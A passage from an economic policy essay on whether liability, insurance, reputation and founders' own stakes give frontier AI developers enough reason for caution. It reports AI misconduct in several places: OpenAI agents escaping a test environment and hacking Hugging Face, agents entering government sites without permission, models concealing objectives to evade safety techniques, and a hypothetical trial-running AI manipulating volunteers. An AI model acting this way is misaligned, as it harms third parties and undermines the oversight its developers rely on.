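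That works only if courts know which precautions to demand, and Weil thinks they usually won't. He says a developer that does all the standard testing would probably escape liability under current law, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts ask whether a driver was speeding, but seldom whether the driver needed such a large car. For AI, the second question would be whether anyone should have trained the model at all. Weil therefore wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where those responsible pay for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. This would cover precautions no judge has thought of, but the most a developer could lose would again be capped at its assets.

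Developers may pay even less than that cap. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider the full amount unfair or bad for society. Victims must also show that the developer's conduct caused their injury, which could be difficult if a criminal used the model or several companies had modified it. The article concludes that lawsuits usefully supplement regulation but are a poor replacement for it.

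Victims could also collect much less than the owners would lose. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value is mostly an estimate of future profits, which a catastrophe could erase before any court reached a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company had about $131 billion on hand. It then received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before expenses, according to Anthropic (2026), and about $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately. If it had spent none of this, it would have about $250 billion. Other creditors would probably want some of that money, because Anthropic has committed to spend about $901 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Singh.

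| What could be at stake | Amount | Share of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most a company can insure, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 0.2% | 0.00003% |
| Anthropic's cash after the share sale | $250 billion | 2.5% | 0.0003% |
| Anthropic's whole value | $1.5 trillion | 15% | 0.002% |

Anthropic's owners could thus lose $1.5 trillion while the victims received at most a sixth of that. Deterrence depends on how much the owners lose, and they would already lose the full amount in bankruptcy, so a larger legal claim after the catastrophe would not add to the deterrence.

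### Charging for near misses

Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would avoid this problem, because developers would owe them while they could still pay. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Under his proposal, the award would also cover the catastrophe that a similarly deceptive but more capable system might have caused.

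The method needs about 500 near misses to cover the survivable catastrophe. Weil admits that it would probably fail with only ten, which would cover $200 billion. Courts would need four million near misses to cover extinction. A rich developer could pay more than its insurer would, but an award that took all of Anthropic's cash would leave none for the next award.

The most dangerous systems may produce the fewest near misses. Weil notes that a system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had the chance to do something more ambitious. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Faults that a model hides from its developer will probably stay hidden from the courts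 too.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) further objects that nobody has used punitive damages in this way before and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also argues that developers might learn little from the awards, because a jury would have to guess how likely and how bad a catastrophe would have been, and the developer would then have to work out from the award which precautions to change. Weil agrees that courts would need better methods for estimating these risks. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for drugs.

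### Making developers pay for one another

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the remainder. Each company's contribution would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American states already do something similar with insurers, whose guaranty associations help pay claims when a member becomes insolvent.

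Pooling would increase what victims could collect. Dina lists Alphabet and SpaceX among the six American companies worth more than Anthropic, so the three together are worth over $4.5 trillion, or 45% of the survivable catastrophe. For comparison, Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. But a catastrophe caused by one developer's model would probably make investors sell their stakes in the others too, which would shrink the pool just when victims needed it.

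Competitors would pay only after the company responsible had used up everything it had. This is Friedman's main answer to the objection that companies will be less careful if their competitors share the bill. He also observes that victims already bear the unpaid part of the harm and have no way to make a developer behave better. Competitors would understand the technology and might insist on audits or safety agreements.

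If the company responsible has to go bankrupt first, though, it loses no more than it would today, so its owners have no new financial reason to be careful. The extra deterrence comes entirely from its competitors. It is unclear whether they could do much, since a company is likely to resist letting a competitor inspect its unreleased model. Friedman suggests that the law should exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules, and that developers might form a joint insurer with better terms for safer members, as large American law firms have done.

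He also sees a case for keeping the company that caused the disaster in business. It might be close to a safety breakthrough, or, if it failed, a less careful competitor might buy its technology and hire its staff. The other companies could lend it the money and be repaid over time. But owners who expect a rescue have less to fear, so the loan would weaken the deterrence that the bankruptcy condition preserves.

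### Compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the approach that governments have taken to nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, and for events that could easily have become catastrophic, even if they had not been careless. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Because insurers would have to pay for accidents, Trout expects them to study the risks, monitor developers, advise developers on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation.

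Weil draws a different lesson from nuclear power. He thinks capping liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for the most capable AI systems.

Insurance alone would barely change a large developer's financial incentives. If an insurer accurately prices $20 billion of cover, a precaution that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points reduces the premium by $20 million. The owners of a $1.5 trillion company already gain 75 times as much from the same precaution. The owners of a $1 billion start-up gain only $1 million from it without insurance, so the lower premium would be worth 20 times as much to them. Compulsory insurance would therefore increase caution most among small developers, if they could afford it.

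For large developers, the benefit would have to come from what insurers know and demand. Trout examines this more closely in his later article. An insured company has less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay. Insurers can offset this by making the company pay part of each loss, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Critics have found cases where insurers instead charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

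Trout concludes that ordinary insurance is unlikely to make AI much safer without government intervention. He proposes that the law encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. With no competitors, it wouldn't have to undercut anyone on price. Trout would also prohibit a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns, because it would then be supervising itself.

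None of this provides enough money to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity for one caused by AI, and that warning also applies to a specialized insurer unless developers put much more of their own money into it. An insurer also has to know roughly how likely an accident is, and even developers disagree widely about that.

A government could promise to cover the losses that private insurers can't, as the United States already does to some extent for terrorism. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that such a program would be better than Weil's punitive damages if the government could charge each developer accurately for the risk it created. The program would lead to less litigation, and developers could see more clearly from the fee which risks to reduce.

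A fee of this kind isn't limited by what would be left of the company after a catastrophe, as damages are. In the earlier example, a precaution that lowered the probability of the survivable catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the fee by $10 billion, which is exactly what the precaution is worth to society. The owners would then have reason to take every precaution that is worth more to society than it costs.

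The government's promise to pay would be worthless in the case of extinction because, as the paper acknowledges, the government couldn't pay either. It could still charge the fee, but for a model with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $80 trillion, more than 50 times Anthropic's value. No developer could pay that, so charging the full price of the risk would amount to banning the model.

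## Developers' own lives and reputations

The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction like everyone else. Many people find this reassuring, because hardly anyone would build a machine that they expected to kill them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If AI causes human extinction, the people who built it will die too.
2. They want to live.
3. They understand the danger.
4. Their decisions affect how likely it is.
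5. So they will be as careful as the rest of humanity would want them to be.

This covers only extinction. If the survivable catastrophe killed a million people at random, an executive would have a 1-in-8,000 chance of dying. Lowering the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1.25 to the executive as personal protection.

Builders may also misjudge the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they give examples of inventors who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe.

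Even if developers understand the danger perfectly and want very much to live, they can still take far less care than 8 billion other people would like.

### One life each

Suppose an executive and a customer each value their own life at $10 million and care only about survival. A precaution that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $10,000 to the executive, while switching to a safer product is worth $0.0001 to the customer. The executive's reason to act is 100 million times stronger entirely because the executive's decision changes the risk 100 million times as much.

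Even so, $10,000 is very little compared with the $80 trillion that the precaution is worth to the world. A founder who owns 1.3% of the company bears 1.3% of its spending, so they would approve spending at most about $770,000 of the company's money for the sake of their own survival.

But the $10 million figure must be far too low for a billionaire. A month's delay that costs a $1.5 trillion company 1% of its value costs this founder about $200 million. A founder who valued their life at $10 million would refuse the delay even if it were the only way to avoid certain death.

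Jones's estimate that a life is worth about 180 years of consumption gives a more plausible number. For a founder who has $20 billion and spends 3% of it a year, that comes to $108 billion. This can exceed the founder's wealth because it is a rate for valuing small risks. At that rate, the founder would pay roughly $100 million, or half a percent of the fortune, to avoid a 0.1% chance of death. The true figure could be lower for a founder who lives modestly, or higher for one to whom another $100 million makes no difference.

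A founder who values their own life at $100 billion would want the company to spend up to $7.7 billion on the precaution, compared with the $6.5 billion justified by the fear of losing a fortune. These amounts shouldn't be added, because part of the value of staying alive is being able to enjoy the fortune. The founder would also accept the month's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.2 percentage points.

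So a rich executive's wish to live could be enough to justify a good deal of testing and research. But an executive guided only by that wish takes into account about a millionth of the harm, so the founder would turn down a $10 billion precaution worth 8,000 times its price to the world.

### When a selfish person would gamble

The other side of the choice is what the executive gains by going ahead. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system kills everyone, *G* what the person gains if it doesn't, and *W* the value of the person's own life. A purely selfish person gambles if

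(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *W*

| Chance that everyone dies | Gain needed, compared with the value of one's life | If that life is worth $10 million | If it is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| 10% | 1/9 | $1.1 million | $11 billion |
| 50% | equal | $10 million | $100 billion |
| 95% | 19 times | $190 million | $1.9 trillion |

A selfish executive would make the right choice for the world if everyone stood to gain as much as the executive, relative to the value of their lives. But everyone would face the same risk of death, and a founder would gain far more from success than most people would.

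The prospect of wealth affects the decision less than one might expect. A founder who sees a 10% risk needs a gain of $11 billion to justify taking it, and a successful AI company might well provide that. But the second $20 billion probably benefits anyone less than the first, and someone already rich has a very pleasant life to lose. Fame may matter more to such people, because money can't buy the distinction of having built the first superhuman AI.

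AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) shows that even people who care unusually much about humanity might deploy an AI system that could be catastrophic. In one example, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model will prove dangerous, and they value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. Their expected loss from deploying the model is therefore less than a tenth of what their career is worth to them, while calling it off would severely damage that career. If stopping would end their career, they would have to value humanity's future 100 times as much as their career to stop.

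Developers also have less at stake personally when the danger is further off. AI Impacts points out that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it. In those scenarios, developers can enjoy their rewards whether or not the catastrophe eventually happens, and older developers may die of other causes before it does.

Some people hope that AI will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years, and successful AI would add 40 more. If they care only about how many years they live, they should accept any risk of extinction below 50%. For someone with 20 years left and the same 40 to gain, the limit is 67%.

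These limits assume that developers must build the system now or never, but they can usually wait. An American of 40 has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, and so loses very little by waiting a year for the longer life. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Even an executive who wants AI mainly to live longer should therefore be quite patient, unless a competitor is about to build the same thing.

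Many people's caution fails at that last condition. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk of extinction is 10% if they join a developer and 9.9% if they don't. Joining adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so a gain worth one 900th of their life is enough to justify it. At $10 million per life, that is about $11,000, and the salary is many times that. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in June 2025, when he said that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator. He added that even if it turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

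The wish to survive can even make a developer work faster. Executives who think their competitors are more reckless may believe that extinction becomes less likely if they build advanced AI first. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) lists this belief among the reasons why the leading companies press on. The others are the idea that somebody else will do it anyway, a "we can handle it" culture and short-term commercial pressure.

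Häggström thinks developers should stop. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your two closest relatives. Anyone sane would decline. By the rule above, five minutes would have to be worth over $100,000 to you to justify the risk. Häggström grants that a new AI model offers much more than five minutes, but it puts 8 billion people at risk, and hardly any of them have been asked. This is a strong moral argument, but it has less force with a selfish executive who gives no weight to other people's lives and stands to gain enormously.

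He also warns against accepting a small risk over and over. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If developers instead accepted a 2% chance with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that cold calculation explains most of what developers do. They suspect that many executives are used to talking about terrible risks but have never really imagined causing a catastrophe. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger would have no selfish reason to continue, since at a 95% risk the prize would have to be worth 19 times as much as the person's life. Such a person might still join if they thought their part made no difference. For an executive whose decision did matter, the disagreement is largely about the size of the risk, because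 a selfish person might well go ahead at 1% but almost nobody would at 95%.

### What accidents do to a company's reputation

Concern for its reputation deters a developer only if customers, investors and possible recruits would survive the accident and know which company was responsible. As with legal damages, the deterrent stops growing once an accident is bad enough to destroy the company. Reputation should therefore work best against accidents well short of a catastrophe, though those accidents might teach developers to be careful before something worse happens.

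How much misconduct damages a company's reputation depends largely on who is harmed. The economists John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial companies and other listed firms that regulators had fined. When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the companies' market value fell by about nine times the penalty. When it had harmed third parties, they found no such loss. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found something similar for American companies that broke environmental laws. Those companies' market value fell by roughly what they had to pay in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations can explain little of the loss.

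This makes sense if people mostly use a company's reputation to predict how it will treat them. A bank that has cheated customers will probably cheat others, but a factory that pollutes can still sell its customers good paint.

Cleanup costs, compensation and fines, rather than damage to its reputation, can explain most of the lasting fall in BP's value after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. By late June, BP's share price had fallen by 55%, wiping out about $100 billion. The share price had recovered around half of the loss by the end of the year, and BP later put its total bill for the disaster at about $65 billion before tax.

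BP's customers reacted much less than its investors. Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings found that BP stations sold 4.2% less fuel in the month after the spill began, and earned 2.9 cents less on each gallon. Prices fell less where BP had previously done more advertising about its concern for the environment. If AI customers are similar, a developer might protect its sales more cheaply by advertising its concern for safety than by making its models safer.

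### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

AI has had one accident that tests this fairly well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI announced the hack itself on July 21, so there was no doubt whose agents they were.

Evidence soon emerged that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. According to the company's own report, as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In September, the New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the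 passage Marcus (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

OpenAI's revenue rose despite the break-in. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported revenue of $10 billion in the three months to September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the growth to demand for newer models and business products. Revenue might have risen faster without the break-in, but any effect was too small to see in these figures.

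OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below OpenAI's target. Forlini attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out only in mid-November, so it can't explain the lack of growth in October. Anthropic and Google were also competing hard for the same customers. Some buyers may have left because of the break-in once their contracts allowed it, but the reporting contains no evidence of this.

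Investors didn't obviously lower their valuation of OpenAI either. The company raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In September, two months after the break-in, it sought $1.4 trillion, and in October it cut this to $1.25 trillion because some investors thought the price too high, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). The lower figure was still 47% above March's. But it was only an asking price, and by December OpenAI was struggling to raise even $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) attributes investors' earlier retreat to a general fall in AI stocks.

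The break-in may have helped to delay OpenAI's public share sale. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman ruled out a sale in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". But in June, before the break-in, the company was already leaning toward 2027, and markets were unsettled.

The reaction also affected other companies. Many people worried that freely downloadable models would soon be capable of similar attacks. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days, many AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. If one developer's carelessness causes an accident that leads to rules for everybody, its competitors bear some of the consequences.

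Hugging Face, the victim, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which is less than a day of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

California's lawsuit may cost OpenAI more. On November 16 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for endangering the public and called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, make it change its practices and take away any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major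 AI lab had identified. At least eight other states were already suing it over harm to ChatGPT's users. An order to change how it tests models could slow OpenAI down considerably. The demand for profits may cost it less, since it expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

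## What founders' declared fear of extinction shows

Founders have selfish reasons for caution because they could lose their money, lives and reputations in a catastrophe. Under the decision rule, even a slight concern for strangers should outweigh all of these reasons together. The earlier example of a precaution that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $80 trillion to the world, but its value to a founder depends on the weight they give other people.

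| Weight on others | Value the founder puts on a stranger's life | Value of the precaution to the founder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 billion |

The first row counts only the founder's own life, at $10 million. A billionaire's higher valuation could raise it to $100 million.

At a weight of one in 10,000, the precaution is worth $8 billion to a single founder, while all the owners of a $1.5 trillion company together make a financial gain of $1.5 billion from it. That founder, with a 1.3% stake, would approve spending up to about $600 billion of the company's money on the precaution.

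Suppose a month's delay would cost about $200 million and lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation, so the delay would be worth it for other people's sake to a founder who valued each stranger's life at just $25. Hardly anyone would value a life at less. Founders who turn down such a delay probably doubt that it would lower the risk that much, or they never multiply their concern by 8 billion people.

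Founders who say that AI might kill everyone reveal little about how much weight they give to harm to other people. They are stating a belief about the probability of extinction, and a completely selfish person who expected to die too could sincerely say the same. Someone could also believe in the danger and not mind it much. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans against future machines.

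### Who has said what

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10% to 25%. His words could also cover a catastrophe that humanity survives, though journalists often present the figure as his probability of extinction. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Musk's estimate has hovered between 10% and 20%. Hassabis has not given a number but has said the risk isn't zero.

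Altman's tone has changed the most. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he didn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside he named was disruption to jobs. Amodei also sounded more cheerful that year, when he published an essay about how well things could go. He returned to the risks in January 2026.

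Both men publicly expressed much more worry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

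Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop. Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman's two fears were losing control of AI and letting one person, company or country use it to dominate everyone else. Musk supported a slowdown too.

Other technology executives have mostly dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use, compared AI to a microwave oven.

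### The warning to investors

Anthropic's prospectus, made public in October 2026, has an unusually long list of risks, at about 70,000 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's sentence on extinction, which says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, and warns that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

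That wording doesn't commit the company to a view of its own. A month earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote far more bluntly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade, according to The State of AI.

Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies include warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Once its chief executive had talked publicly about a 10% to 25% chance of disaster, leaving the subject out would have been legally risky. But the warning doesn't look much like advertising either. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wanted to sound normal, so it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

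### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Altman's and Amodei's talk of extinction is probably not just marketing. If it helped sell AI, Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang would have had good reason to join in. Altman and Amodei might also have talked about extinction more as they raised more money, but for a while they talked about it less. Both were worried before they had a company to promote. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic.

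Yet a reputation for worrying can be good for business. *The State of AI* argues that Anthropic has lost little by discussing existential risk and that doing so has set its products apart from competitors'. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it was confident the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of the company's thousands of recruits came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. Other companies may therefore overestimate how much recruits care.

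The timing of the call to slow down also suited Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leader usually loses least if everybody slows down equally. Altman and Musk responded favorably to the proposal even though Anthropic was ahead of them.

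Marketing therefore better explains when and how forcefully executives talk about extinction than why they believe AI could cause it. It is harder to explain why people who believe this keep developing AI.

### Sincere, but going ahead

A founder who sincerely fears extinction might still build AI for fame, money or power, but might also do it for other people's sake. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He considers a complete halt neither possible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that careful companies can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that companies couldn't make AI safe.

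Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. A year's delay would then save lives on balance only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. How much someone values other people's lives doesn't change this threshold, because both delay and extinction would kill other people. The real threshold must be much lower, since even an excellent AI system would take years to cure everything and couldn't prevent every death. But someone who cares a great deal about strangers, and is very optimistic about medicine, might sincerely want to hurry.

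Amodei also thinks that the chance of disaster from building AI isn't fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, his 10% to 25% estimate is a poor measure of the danger that Anthropic itself adds, and the company might even reduce the total. Mowshowitz doubts that ordinary caution and good management are enough. He also objects that a company racing to set an example makes its competitors race too.

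A founder's choices therefore reveal only the product of how much the founder cares about other people and how much the founder thinks those choices affect the risk. A founder who refuses a costly delay may not care about other people, or may think the delay wouldn't protect them.

### What caution has cost

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve their alignment and make them harder to steal. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and that some launches had slipped. It was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of the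 most senior people who build its models, and had already moved dozens.

If a month's delay costs each founder about $200 million, a six-week delay costs about $280 million. A founder could accept that loss without any concern for strangers, because someone who valued their own life at $100 billion would accept it to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points.

It isn't clear that the delay cost the founders anything, and it is good evidence of their concern for others only if they expected it to cost them something. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of over $100 billion on a value of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the time.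 Investors may also have thought that the company could afford to wait, or that a safer model would sell better.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. He wants the law to require every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as the wait he adopted alone, which gives some idea of how much his caution depends on competitors.

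OpenAI has accepted delays as well. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models in September, after its agents had entered government websites without permission. A week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but didn't meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorized actions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about seven weeks afterwards. The delay protected customers as well as third parties, since customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions either. The same month, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's speed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI executives had reportedly told worried employees the opposite before the break-in.

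Figures on safety spending are scarce. Anthropic did not disclose the amount in its prospectus, where it described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. In a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). As a measure of what Anthropic gives up for other people, 6% could be too low because it leaves out salaries, or too high because some safety research also improves the product. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, according to the same article.

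Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude is probably the clearest case of it accepting real harm to itself, although the refusal had little to do with extinction.

### Promises that can change

Developers have weakened some of their most demanding promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

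A founder who cared a lot about other people could have made both changes, since a pause may protect hardly anyone if competitors go ahead, but so could one who had lost interest in safety. Either way, a promise to stop only if others stop is worth much less to the public, because each company can wait for another to go first.

Anthropic now publishes many of its plans as goals that it can revise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives those it has completed or "meaningfully modified". One goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. It reached that goal in October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy on how fast development should go.

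In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Anthropic slowed down on its own, though only for six weeks. By then it was arguably acting more cautiously, even though its promises had become weaker.

OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on controlling superhuman AI, then dissolved the team within a year. In July 2026 it merged safety into research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

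A reorganization is ambiguous evidence. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model may catch problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to object if they report to someone whose job is to finish the model. Repeated departures are more worrying than any single reorganization.

### Giving away 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. The pledges were worth about $79 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and about $113 billion at the November 20 share price. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom.

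If the founders keep their word, their gift will be one of the largest in history and good evidence that they care about other people. Each of them would still have about $4 billion, so they could live as comfortably as before. They also wouldn't lose much power, because a founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the public offering and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes.

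The pledge doesn't remove a founder's financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If the company doubles in value, the charities receive twice as much. A founder who cares about the charities' work will want that almost as much as someone who plans to keep the money, and perhaps more.

The pledge could even make a founder less careful with the fortune. A second $10 billion adds little to anyone's personal comfort, but a charity may be able to do nearly as much good with it as with the first. A founder who thinks of the money as the charity's therefore has less reason to protect it and more reason to gamble on increasing it. For a founder who valued every dollar equally, the most the company should spend on the 0.1-point precaution would fall from $6.5 billion to $1.5 billion, the same as for a diversified shareholder.

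Consistent altruists should nevertheless put safety far ahead of the donation. The most effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so one founder's $16 billion would save 3.2 million people. That equals the expected deaths from a 0.04 percentage point increase in the probability of extinction. If a month's delay cost the charities 1% of the money, they would save 32,000 fewer people, but lowering the probability of extinction by just 0.0004 percentage points would make up for that.

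People don't always do this calculation, though. Founders may find it easier to excuse their own ambition if most of the money goes to a good cause.

### Who chooses to build

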